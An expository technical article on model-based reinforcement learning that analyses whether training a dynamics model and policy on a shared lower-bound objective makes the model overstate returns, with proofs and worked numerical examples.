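# Whether a dynamics model trained on the policy's objective overstates the policy's return

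## Dynamics models, policies and training both on one objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from rewards which actions to take. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a predictive model of its environment and practices in that model, because real trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Most methods train the model only for accuracy. A smaller group trains it on the same objective as the agent's behavior, so the model's training score rises when the agent appears to earn more reward. This could push the model toward predicting more reward than the real environment delivers.

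### States, actions and two kinds of return

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (the joint angles and speeds of a robot, for instance), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The dynamics, written p, are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

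A dynamics model, or world model, is a learned distribution q over the next state, given the current state and action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that some researchers also include a reward predictor in a world model, and that others use the term for any general-purpose simulator that supports planning and causal reasoning.

A policy's real return is the discounted reward it earns on average in the real environment, and its model return is the discounted reward it earns on average in the learned model. If the model return is higher, the model overstates the policy's return by the difference.

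Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left for a certain reward of 6, or right for a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The run ends after one turn, so the real returns are 6 for left and 2 for right. A model that sets the probability of the 10 at 0.5 gives the right turn a model return of 5, which overstates its real return by 3. A policy trained in that model would still turn left, because 5 is less than 6.

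### Fitting the model, then training the policy inside it

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic algorithm as a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, records the transitions, updates the model and then updates the policy. DreamerV3, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers, fits its model to real experience and then improves the policy on trajectories that the model generates. Dreamer 4 learned long-horizon behavior in Minecraft from previously recorded data.

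The model update usually uses maximum likelihood, which picks the available model that gives the highest average log-probability to the next states in the recorded data. The calculation does not use reward. With plentiful data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution of next states and q is the model's. This divergence is the average of log p minus log q over real outcomes. It measures how much more surprising those outcomes are, on average, to someone who relies on q than to someone who knows p, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

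KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a model predicts that the right turn always gives a reward of 10. KL(p‖q), which averages over real outcomes, is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to something that happens four times in five. KL(q‖p), which averages over the model's own outcomes, is only log 5, or about 1.61. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes a model without limit for leaving out bad outcomes that really occur, while an objective built on KL(q‖p) gives a small, finite penalty for the same omission.

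The theoretical case for maximum likelihood rests on the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return. Wei and colleagues' version of the bound has one term for the model's KL error on the recorded data and another for how far the current policy has moved from the policy that collected the data. Both terms grow with 1/(1−γ)², which makes the bound loose in practice. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL error of just 0.0001, the first term alone is about 140, although no policy can earn a return above 100.

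### How a policy exploits a fixed model

A model can be accurate on average and still contain a few badly wrong transitions. Policy training searches for high return, so it tends to find those transitions when they raise the predicted return. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which an agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall that the model fails to treat as solid.

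This can happen even when the errors don't favor high reward. If many plans have nearly equal real worth and each predicted return has its own random error, the plan with the highest prediction is likely to have a positive error. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* that, for independent Gaussian errors of scale σ, the expected optimism of the chosen plan grows like σ√(2 log L), where L is the number of near-tied plans. So a model trained only on data can overstate the return of the policy that training selects, even if it is unbiased for policies picked in advance. Any overstatement under a joint objective has to be compared with that baseline.

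Exploitation can be severe, but it is not universal. In an appendix to *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), nine configurations of one algorithm learn to balance a pendulum, and in some of them the policy earns a high reward inside the model but scores close to zero in the true environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task called Acrobot Swingup, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which limits how far an error can carry. One task is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

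*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition of exploitability. A model is exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. On any policy set with enough continuous freedom, including the set of all near-optimal policies, every model is exploitable unless it orders all policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same return. The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair. A companion result bounds the size of these reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probability for any event one step ahead is off by at most 0.001. At γ = 0.9, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 0.1 in the model and also lose to it by more than about 0.1 in the real environment, where the maximum return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the same one-step accuracy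 gives a bound of about 10, out of a maximum return of 100.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that making a model more accurate may not increase the policy's reward. The model is trained to maximize likelihood while the policy is trained to maximize reward, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other. They called this objective mismatch. Across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, they found no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data that covered the whole range of states.

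In their most telling experiment, they attacked a trained cart-and-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Because they deliberately searched for a bad model, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that likelihood can't be used to distinguish the two models.

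Lu and colleagues found the same gap in current systems that predict from images. When they trained models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of actions improved significantly in only 7. On a cube-moving task, error fell by 23%, but the chosen plans did not measurably improve. Their explanation is that a planner only compares candidate plans, so an error that shifts every candidate's predicted cost by the same amount does not change the choice. In the original models, these shared shifts made up between 35% and 83% of the variance in cost error.

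### One objective for both

One response to objective mismatch is to train the model and the policy to increase the same quantity, called a joint objective. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes this so that an update to the model also improves the quantity the policy is trained to increase. A joint objective removes the conflict between model and policy, but whether training on it improves the real return depends on the quantity chosen.

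The model return itself is the simplest candidate for a shared objective, but it fails. Suppose the model in the junction example is trained only to raise the policy's model return. For the right turn, moving probability from the empty outcome to the 10 raises the objective, so training continues until the model predicts the 10 with certainty. The objective doesn't tie the prediction for the left turn to its real outcome either, so the model comes to predict a 10 there too. In general, such a model predicts the best outcome after every action. Both turns now have a model return of 10, so the objective doesn't favor either one. If the robot turns right, the model return overstates the policy's return by 8.

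Restricting the model to outcomes that can really happen is a partial repair, and it leaves the robot worse off. The model return is now 6 for left and 10 for right, so the policy turns right and earns 2 on average, when turning left would have earned 6.

The same failure appears in the more principled framework from which the joint objectives derive. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews methods that treat success as an observed event, more probable where reward is high, and then infer which actions and outcomes led to it. If the inference can change the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions, an action's value becomes the log of the average of exp(reward) over its real outcomes. One very good outcome dominates that average. In the junction, left scores 6 and right scores log(0.2·e¹⁰ + 0.8), or about 8.39, and the inferred dynamics raise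 the probability of the 10 from 20% to above 99.9%. This model is optimistic because it gives high-return outcomes more probability than the environment does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the effect to the agent's implicit assumption that it can influence the dynamics.

The strength of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing them by 10 before taking exponentials, and multiplying the result by 10 afterward, lowers the right turn's score to about 2.95, so the robot goes left. Levine's remedy is more thorough. It fixes the dynamics in the inference to the real ones and lets only the actions vary. Methods that train the model and policy jointly lack this safeguard because they replace the real dynamics p with a learned q.

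Eysenbach and colleagues instead add a log-ratio penalty, log p minus log q for each transition, which penalizes the agent for transitions that the model makes more likely than they are. Its average under the model is minus KL(q‖p). If the model predicts a 10 on the left turn, which never happens, the penalty is now infinite, and this removes the crudest failure. If the model makes a 10 on the right turn certain, the penalty is only 1.61, which leaves a score of 8.39, still far above the real 2. The penalty alone is therefore not enough. Eysenbach and colleagues also take the logarithm of the reward, and prove that the resulting objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return.

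### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A model overstates a policy's return when the model return is too high, but this doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If a model predicts a return of 16 for the left turn and 12 for the right turn, it overstates both by 10, and the robot still turns left. The naive model that predicts 10 everywhere is not exploitable in the strict sense above, because it never ranks two policies in the wrong order, but it gives no guidance on which to choose.

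A model can lead to a worse policy in the real environment without overstating that policy's return. Suppose a model predicts a return of 1 for turning left and 2 for turning right, but the real returns are 6 and 2. The robot turns right and gets 4 less than it would have by turning left. Comparing the policy's predicted and actual returns would not reveal the mistake, because both are 2.

Drift toward predictable dynamics changes where the agent goes. Suppose the robot can also wait, which always gives a reward of 1. If the model cannot represent what happens on the left turn, and the resulting penalty of 5.5 lowers that turn's score from 6 to 0.5, the robot waits. The model correctly predicts a return of 1, but the robot gives up the additional 5 it would have received by turning left. Some of this pressure is intentional. *Simplifying Model-Based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues,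 2022) trains the policy to seek reward while keeping the agent in states where the model is accurate, which also protects against the policy exploiting the model's errors. Whether the drift helps or harms depends on how much reward lies in states that are hard to predict.

Joint objectives also differ from another response to mismatch, which trains a model to predict value correctly. Wei and colleagues class both approaches as decision-aware. A value-aware loss penalizes error in the value of the predicted next state. It does not penalize a model that predicts a guaranteed reward of 2 for the right turn, because the value is correct even though no such outcome exists. It would heavily penalize a predicted reward of 10, whereas the same prediction would improve the score of a model trained to raise value.

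The lower bound applies to the objective after the penalty and logarithm are applied, while overstatement refers to the uncorrected model return. Does a valid lower bound on real return prevent overstatement, worse policies and drift, or does another part of the algorithms that work prevent them?

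## The proof that the objective never exceeds real return, and why its best model is still optimistic

Taking the logarithm of the reward, as Eysenbach and colleagues do, fixes the junction example. With the log-ratio penalty alone, the right turn scored 8.39 under a model that always predicted the reward of 10. With the logarithm, the same model gives the right turn a score of log 10 − log 5 = log 2, where log 10 comes from the reward and −log 5 from the penalty. This is exactly the logarithm of the turn's real return, 2, so the robot turns left for the certain 6. The model still predicts a return of 10 for the right turn. The proof of the lower bound shows how the score can be accurate when the model is not.

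### Return as the chance of success

The proof assumes that every run ends in success or failure, and that a trajectory τ (the whole sequence of states and actions in a run) succeeds with probability proportional to its discounted return R(τ). A policy's chance of success is then proportional to its real return, so the policy most likely to succeed also earns the most. The constant of proportionality does not change which policy is best, because after taking logarithms it adds the same amount to every policy's score. The framework that Levine reviews uses the exponential of the reward instead, which leads to a bound on a different quantity.

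Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory when the policy acts in the real environment, and q(τ) its probability when the same policy acts in the model. The real return is the average of R(τ) under p, written E_p[R]. If the model covers every real outcome, multiplying and dividing by q(τ) turns this into an average over the model's trajectories:

E_p[R] = E_q[R · p/q]

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 10 and 1, for example, the logarithm of the average is 1.70 and the average of the logarithms is 1.15. Here the inequality gives

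log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log p − log q]

Both p(τ) and q(τ) contain the same probabilities for the starting state and the policy's actions. These cancel in log p(τ) − log q(τ), which leaves the sum of the log-ratio penalties for the individual transitions.

The inequality holds however bad the model is. A model that omits some real outcomes leaves their positive returns out of the average, which can only lower the right-hand side. A model that produces impossible outcomes gets a score of minus infinity.

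### From whole runs to single steps

Reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each step, but log R(τ) is the logarithm of a sum, which does not split into one term per step. Eysenbach and colleagues address this by treating the discount as a random stopping time. In this version, a run stops after each step with probability 1−γ, and only the reward at the final step counts. The run stops at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, a geometric distribution. The average final reward is (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), so dividing it by 1−γ gives the discounted return.

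The proof then uses Jensen's inequality twice, moving the logarithm first inside the average over stopping times and then inside the average over trajectories. The first step lowers the bound whenever the reward varies over time. The second lowers it unless the model's probabilities exactly offset the differences in reward between trajectories.

For a run that stops at step H, what remains is the logarithm of one reward and a log-ratio for every transition up to that point. The reward at step t counts only if the run stops there, which has probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The log-ratio at step t counts whenever the run has lasted that long, which has probability γᵗ. Collecting the terms gives the theorem:

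log(real return) ≥ E_q[r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + γ²r̃₂ + …]

r̃ₜ = (1−γ) log rₜ + log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − (1−γ) log(1−γ)

The quantity r̃ₜ is the augmented reward. Its last term is a constant that accounts for the division by 1−γ.

The factor 1−γ in front of log rₜ sets the weight of reward relative to realism. At γ = 0.99, doubling the reward at the current step raises the score by about 0.007. A transition that the model makes twice as likely as it really is lowers the score by 0.69 when it occurs, which is 100 times as much. Doubling the reward at every step from now on would also raise the score by 0.69. Doubling a transition's probability therefore leaves the score roughly unchanged if that transition doubles all later reward.

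Wei and colleagues restate the bound without the factors of 1−γ, and in that form the inequality can fail. With a constant reward of e (about 2.72) and γ = 0.9, the logarithm of the return is 3.30, but the discounted sum of the log rewards is 10.

### What the theorem requires and what it covers

Every reward must be positive, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The empty outcome in the junction example breaks this rule, and the score there stays finite only because the model never produces that outcome. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has no real effect, since it adds the same amount to both sides of the bound, but adding a constant to them changes the bound, sometimes by a lot.

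The theorem holds for any policy and any model, however inaccurate. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast this with an earlier lower bound that held only near previous models and policies. The difference matters because training selects the model and policy with the highest score, and the highest of many unbiased estimates is too high on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The exact score avoids this effect because it never exceeds the logarithm of the real return, however long training runs. But a working algorithm has to estimate the log-ratio with a classifier, whose errors can break the bound.

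The guarantee also loosens more slowly with model error than the simulation lemma's bound does. At γ = 0.99, a KL error of 0.0001 per step made the lemma's bound useless, but it lowers the score in the new bound by only 0.01, which reduces the guaranteed return by about 1%. The comparison is inexact because the new bound uses KL(q‖p) on the states the policy visits in the model, while the lemma uses KL(p‖q) on recorded data, and because taking the logarithm also loosens the new bound.

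### A higher bound can mean a lower return

Those losses can be large even when the model is perfect. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a policy earns 0.01 per step for ten steps and 1 per step after that. At γ = 0.9 its real return is about 3.55. The bound guarantees only 0.50, because the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight and the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6. No other model can raise the bound, because any model that differs from the real deterministic dynamics along the policy's path predicts a transition that cannot happen and scores minus infinity.

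Now suppose that another policy earns 0.06 at every step. Its real return is 0.60, and so is its bound, because moving the logarithm inside the average loses nothing when the reward is constant. Training on the bound would therefore select this steady policy over the one with the delayed reward. That switch would raise the bound, which is only a guaranteed minimum, from 0.50 to 0.60, but lower the real return from 3.55 to 0.60. Wei and colleagues' claim that improving the bound guarantees better performance is therefore too strong.

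The problem depends on how close the rewards come to zero. Adding 1 to every reward raises both real returns by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. The bound then guarantees 12.8 for the delayed policy, whose real return is 13.6, and 10.6 for the steady one, so it ranks them correctly. The disadvantage is that the logarithm flattens as rewards grow, so a given difference in reward counts for less against the log-ratio penalty. The objective therefore pushes the policy harder toward places where the model is accurate.

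In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues give a tighter bound that replaces the fixed stopping probabilities with learned ones. Its augmented reward is

log rₜ + log(γᵗ/gₜ) + (Gₜ/gₜ)(log p − log q)

where gₜ is the learned probability of stopping at step t and Gₜ is the probability that the run lasts at least until step t. Setting gₜ = (1−γ)γᵗ gives back the simpler bound. The best choice is to make gₜ proportional to the discounted reward at each step, so that gₜ = γᵗrₜ/R(τ). For the delayed policy, this gives the first ten steps 1.8% of the weight instead of 65%, and the bound rises to exactly log 3.55.

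Eysenbach and colleagues have no algorithm for maximizing this version. One difficulty is that the best stopping probabilities depend on the return of the entire trajectory, which an agent does not know until the run is over. Their algorithm is based on the simpler bound, which remains loose.

### The best model is the real one, reweighted by return

With the best stopping probabilities, the tighter bound reduces to the inequality for whole trajectories. Its right-hand side can be rearranged into

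log E_p[R] − KL(q‖q*), where q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ)/E_p[R]

A KL divergence is never negative, so this line proves the bound again. The score falls short of the logarithm of the real return by exactly the divergence between the model and q*, which makes q* the best model. It weights the real probability of each trajectory by the trajectory's return, so it matches the real dynamics only if every possible trajectory has the same return.

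In the proof, q* is the distribution of trajectories given that the run succeeded, so it overstates how often the real dynamics lead to success. The inference framework has the same optimism, and Levine notes that it penalizes the agent for deviating from the real dynamics. The log-ratio is this penalty, and it limits the optimism without removing it, because a small distortion toward high return raises the objective more than the penalty lowers it.

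The first of two complications with the formula for q* is that the best model may need memory. An ordinary dynamics model is Markovian, meaning it predicts the next state from the current state and action alone. Suppose an agent's final step is a gamble that adds 10 or 1 to its return with equal chance. If the agent has collected nothing so far, q* gives the 10 a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If it has already collected 90, the possible totals are 100 and 91, and the probability is only 52%. The state and action are the same in both cases, so a Markovian model cannot give both probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that models with memory, such as recurrent networks or transformers, might therefore speed up learning even on Markovian tasks, but they do not test the idea.

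q* also reweights the starting state and the policy's own random choices, which a dynamics model cannot change. A policy that flips a fair coin between a guaranteed return of 10 and a guaranteed return of 1 has a real return of 5.5. The model cannot make the coin favor the 10, so the score stays at the average of log 10 and log 1, which corresponds to a return of 3.16. In general, the tighter bound equals the real return only for a deterministic policy with a fixed starting state.

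The simpler bound has a different best model, but that model is optimistic too. To train the model one transition at a time, Eysenbach and colleagues rewrite the objective as the value of the predicted next state plus the log-ratio. Reward enters the model's training through the value term. The best prediction is q(s′ | s, a) proportional to p(s′ | s, a)·exp(γV(s′)), where V(s′) is the best score that the model can achieve from s′ onward under the current policy. Since exp(V) is the return that the bound guarantees from that state, the model again makes next states with high guaranteed returns more likely than they really are.

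The two versions can be close. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two branches, one with a reward of 10 at every later step and the other with a reward of 1 at every later step. If the reward at the current step is negligible, weighting trajectories by return raises the probability of the better branch from 50% to about 91%. At γ = 0.9, the best model for the simpler bound raises it to 89%. That model is Markovian, so an ordinary dynamics network can represent it.

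### A worked example with two actions

A choice between two actions shows how the score, the model and the decision are related. Action A gives a reward of 10 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. Action B always gives 6, so its average reward is higher by 0.5. Each run lasts one step, and the whole-trajectory bound applies directly.

For A, the best model gives the 10 a probability of 0.91 and the 1 a probability of 0.09. Its model return is 9.18, which overstates the real return by 3.68. B has only one possible outcome, which the model predicts correctly.

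The log-ratio then corrects the score. When the model produces a 10, the reward term is log 10, or 2.30, and the log-ratio subtracts a penalty of 0.60 because the model makes this outcome more likely than it really is, which leaves 1.70. When the model produces a 1, the reward term is zero, and the log-ratio adds a bonus of 1.70 because the model makes this outcome less likely than it really is. Both outcomes score 1.70, which is log 5.5. B scores log 6, or 1.79, so the agent correctly chooses B.

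Without the log-ratio, the agent would compare 9.18 with 6 and choose A. Keeping the logarithm of the reward would not prevent this mistake, because the average log reward under the model is 2.09, which is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of 8.11, still more than 6.

The table below shows how action A fares under other models. The guaranteed return is the exponential of the score.

| Probability of the 10 in the model | Model return of A | Guaranteed return of A |
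|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 (the real probability) | 5.50 | 3.16 |
| 0.70 | 7.30 | 4.62 |
| 0.91 (the best model) | 9.18 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The guaranteed return never exceeds the real return of 5.5, as the theorem requires, while the model return ranges from 1 to 10. An accurate model gives a guarantee of only 3.16, so an agent using it would choose a certain reward of 4 over A. The agent is averse to risk because of the logarithm: a lucky 10 adds less to the average logarithm than to the average reward. The best model's optimism exactly offsets this aversion. Even a model that assigns probability 1 to the 10 gives a higher guarantee than an accurate one.

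In this example, maximizing the joint objective makes an initially accurate model drift toward optimism. The probability it assigns to the return of 10 rises from 0.50 to 0.91. The objective's lower bound on real return improves steadily from 3.16 to 5.50, while the model's overstatement of that return grows from zero to 3.68. The bound remains valid throughout, but tightening it causes the overstatement.

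Eysenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that an optimistic model would overstate the policy's return and so violate their theorem. They answer that the method evaluates the augmented reward, in which the log-ratio compensates for the optimism. This is correct, and the table shows the compensation. The score is therefore valid, but the model's own predictions are still wrong.

### Lower bounds that leave the reward to the policy

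Training a model with a lower bound does not have to make it optimistic. *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a related bound that combines the average log reward the policy earns in the model with a divergence between the transitions it experiences in the model and in the real environment. A model trained to maximize the whole bound would again favor rewarding transitions. Ma and colleagues instead train the model only to reduce the divergence, and they leave the reward term to the policy.

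In the worked example, the best model under this scheme is the accurate one, so training does not push the model toward high-reward outcomes. But a policy that maximizes the log reward in an accurate model is still risk-averse. A is again worth 3.16, so the policy chooses a guaranteed 4 instead. Ma and colleagues describe policy training as standard reinforcement learning inside the learned model. With ordinary reward instead of its logarithm, A gets its correct value of 5.5, but the bound uses the logarithm.

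Another bound avoids the logarithm. Wei and colleagues describe AMPL, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, whose bound is the ordinary model return minus a multiple of the square root of a divergence. AMPL trains the model by weighted maximum likelihood on the recorded transitions. Without a logarithm of the reward, the bound has no risk aversion for an optimistic model to cancel. However, the subtracted term must cover the worst case, so it grows with the largest possible reward and the effective horizon.

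### What else the model gets wrong

The distortion in q* has an exact size. For any quantity f that depends on the trajectory, its average under q* is

E_p[f] + Cov(f, R)/E_p[R]

where Cov(f, R) is the real covariance between f and the return. The model exaggerates anything that tends to accompany high return and understates anything that tends to accompany low return. It gets the average right for quantities that are uncorrelated with return.

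When f is the return itself, the covariance is the variance of the return, so the overstatement is the variance divided by the mean. For action A this is 20.25/5.5, or 3.68. For the right turn at the junction it is 16/2, or 8, which is four times the real return. The overstatement is much smaller when returns vary little. A standard deviation of 10% of the mean overstates the return by 1%, and one of 50% overstates it by 25%.

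The overstatement also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If both rewards from A were 100 higher, the variance would be the same, but the mean would be 105.5 and the overstatement would shrink to 0.19. By contrast, under the inference framework's exponential weighting, adding a constant to the rewards does not change the inferred dynamics.

The model's optimism can be corrected when the ratio p/q is available. *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives the same q* without treating control as inference. It uses importance sampling to estimate the real return, multiplying each reward in the model by the ratio p/q for the transitions leading up to it. The estimate is unbiased for any model that covers all the real outcomes, if the ratio is exact. For nonnegative returns, the model whose estimates vary least is q*. In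 the worked example, an outcome of 10 has a weight of 0.55 and an outcome of 1 has a weight of 5.5, so every sample gives an estimate of exactly 5.5.

Haghgoo and colleagues tested the model and the correction separately in two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car on an icy road may swerve off if it goes too fast. In the other, a car enters an intersection while an oncoming car turns left or right at random. They ran each task with two kinds of network, one of which could represent several distinct outcomes. Adding the correction to the return-weighted model raised the average real return in all four settings. In the intersection task with the more flexible network, the average rose from 31.3 to 97.7.

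The evidence that the return-weighted model does harm on its own is weaker. Haghgoo and colleagues write that it was often worse than a model trained by maximum likelihood, but it was worse in only two of the four settings. Only one drop was large, from 62.7 to 31.4, and each figure comes from just three training runs. The consistent benefit of the correction is better evidence that a model of this kind needs correcting.

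Importance sampling multiplies ratios, which makes it unreliable in long runs because the product can vary enormously. The log-ratio penalty adds terms instead, which is easier to work with, but it gives a lower bound on the return rather than an estimate. Neither method corrects other predictions unless someone also applies the weights to them.

Suppose the low payment from action A results from a safety violation, such as a robot striking a person. The real chance of a violation is 50%, but it is only 9% in the best model. A would therefore pass a rule that rejects any action with more than a 10% chance of a violation. Weighting each violation in the model by 5.5 gives the correct 50%, but violations are rare in the model's samples. Estimating the chance to a given precision therefore takes ten times as many samples as with an accurate model, because q* minimizes variance only for the return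 estimate.

A's score is exactly right throughout this example. The theorem applies only to that penalized score, not to the violation rate, the uncorrected return or any other prediction of the model. It therefore gives no guarantee for an algorithm that trains its policy on the model's ordinary reward, without the log-ratio.

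## Where the guarantee stops holding

The lower bound requires the logarithm of the reward and the exact log-ratio between the real and learned dynamics. An algorithm that keeps the penalty but drops the logarithm can still overstate the policy's return, even if it follows almost the same proof. An algorithm that learns from experience has to estimate the log-ratio because it does not know the real transition probabilities, and training can exploit errors in the estimate. An older kind of bound needs neither the logarithm nor the log-ratio, but it holds only for policies close to the one that collected the data.

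### A lower bound on a different quantity

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm called VMBPO that trains a model and a policy on one objective. They assume that a run succeeds with probability proportional to exp(ηR), where R is the run's total reward and η is a positive number, the temperature, that sets how strongly reward counts. Jensen's inequality then gives

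log E_p[exp(ηR)] ≥ E_q[ηR + log p − log q]

The right-hand side is η times the model return, minus KL(q‖p). VMBPO also penalizes the policy for moving away from a baseline policy, but its penalty on the dynamics is the same log-ratio that Eysenbach and colleagues use.

Both bounds are special cases of one inequality. For any positive function f of the return,

log E_p[f(R)] ≥ E_q[log f(R) + log p − log q]

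Setting f(R) = R gives the bound on the logarithm of the real return, and f(R) = exp(ηR) gives VMBPO's bound. As the model improves, the bound rises toward log E_p[f(R)], so the choice of f determines what the policy ends up maximizing.

One practical advantage of the exponential is that the best model doesn't depend on earlier rewards, because the exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per step. Another is that rewards can be zero or negative, which the logarithm does not allow. As under the simpler logarithmic bound, the best model is biased toward next states with a high score V(s′).

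The disadvantage is that the target is now log E_p[exp(ηR)], the log-likelihood of success, rather than the expected return. Chow and colleagues call their objective a lower bound because it never exceeds this target. Eysenbach and colleagues call it an upper bound on return because, by Jensen's inequality, the target is at least η times the real return, with equality only if every trajectory has the same return. Both descriptions are correct, but the second applies only once the model is close to optimal, since a bad model can still score below the real return.

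When the model is accurate, its log-ratio is zero, so VMBPO's score, divided by η, equals the real return. Any change to the model that raises this score therefore makes it overstate the return. With the logarithm, the score instead starts too low, and optimism corrects it.

In the earlier choice between action A, which pays 10 or 1 with equal probability, and action B, which always pays 6, an accurate model gives A a VMBPO score of 5.5 at η = 1. Training then raises the model's probability of the 10 from 50% to 99.99%. This adds 4.5 to the model return, but the penalty is only log 2, or 0.69. A's score becomes 9.31, so the agent prefers A to B, and would still prefer A if B always paid 9.

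For small η, Eysenbach and colleagues expand the target as

(1/η) log E_p[exp(ηR)] ≈ E_p[R] + (η/2)·Var(R)

The objective therefore rewards the policy for variance. The approximation is poor at η = 1, where it values A at 15.6, above A's maximum possible return. But it correctly predicts that a low enough temperature restores the right decision. In this example, the agent prefers B once η falls below about 0.05.

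At that temperature, the model return of A is still 6.5, which is 1 too high, and the penalty removes only half of the excess. For small η in general, the model return is too high by about η times the variance, and the score is too high by about half as much. Lowering η or scaling down the rewards reduces both errors, but it also makes reward influence the model less.

The policy update compounds the error. VMBPO multiplies the baseline probability of each action by the exponential of its score. If the baseline chooses A and B equally often, the updated policy chooses A 96% of the time. Chow and colleagues use each improved policy as the next baseline in their experiments, so a second round would raise that share to 99.9%.

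VMBPO trains its model on real transitions by maximum likelihood, but it weights each transition by exp(ηr + V(s′) − Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the score of taking action a in state s. In the example, an outcome of 10 has a weight of 2 and an outcome of 1 has a weight of 0.0002. Both outcomes are in the training data, but the bad one has almost no effect on the model. Training on real transitions makes the model less likely to predict outcomes that never happen, but it does not keep the predicted probabilities accurate when the weights depend on reward.

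VMBPO nevertheless performed well on standard benchmarks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Chow and colleagues report an average return of 10,712, compared with 10,652 for MBPO, a similar method that fits its model by ordinary maximum likelihood. Both had standard deviations of roughly 1,000. We can learn little about risk-seeking from this result, because HalfCheetah's dynamics are deterministic, as Eysenbach and colleagues note. When an action has only one possible outcome, the average of the exponentials equals the exponential of the average.

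### Control over the dynamics at a price

VMBPO's preference for risk has the same source as in the inference framework that Levine reviews: the agent acts as if it could change the dynamics by paying a charge. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E_p[exp(V(s′))]

whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_p[V(s′)]

The penalty is too small to deter the agent from removing rare disasters from its model. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise. Its true average reward is −0.01, so doing nothing, for a reward of 0, is slightly better. If the model omits the disaster, the penalty is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and the action's value after the penalty rises to 0.99. The penalty depends only on how much probability the model moves, so it would be the same if the disaster's reward were −1,000,000.

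Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence does not remove the problem. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects optimistic value functions that use a general penalty to risk-seeking measures of value, where the penalty determines the measure. A larger penalty weakens the preference for risk, but some preference remains unless the penalty is always at least as large as the gain from optimism.

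Levine's remedy is to fix the dynamics to the real ones. The log-ratio is then zero for every transition, and the objective reduces to the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The value of an action again depends on the average value of the next state. In the example with A and B, the policy chooses A 38% of the time instead of 96%. It still chooses A sometimes because the entropy term favors some randomness, but it ranks the actions correctly.

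The remedy is hard to combine with a learned model. Chow and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization, already fixes the dynamics in this way and therefore needs real samples, whereas VMBPO can use simulated ones. Fixing the dynamics to a model fitted by maximum likelihood would remove the deliberate optimism, but it would also abandon the joint objective, and the policy could still exploit the model's accidental errors.

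*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the problem by inferring which policy is best instead of which trajectory led to success. It weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return, exp(E[R]), whereas inference over successful trajectories uses the expected exponential of the return, E[exp(R)]. For a single choice, this gives the same action probabilities as Levine's remedy, so A again gets 38%. Tolpin illustrates the difference with actions whose reward is either 1 or 0. In this example, the trajectory method gives the wrong probabilities but still ranks the actions correctly, because E[exp(R)] rises with the probability of a reward of 1. The ranking can reverse only if the actions' rewards differ in size as well as in probability.

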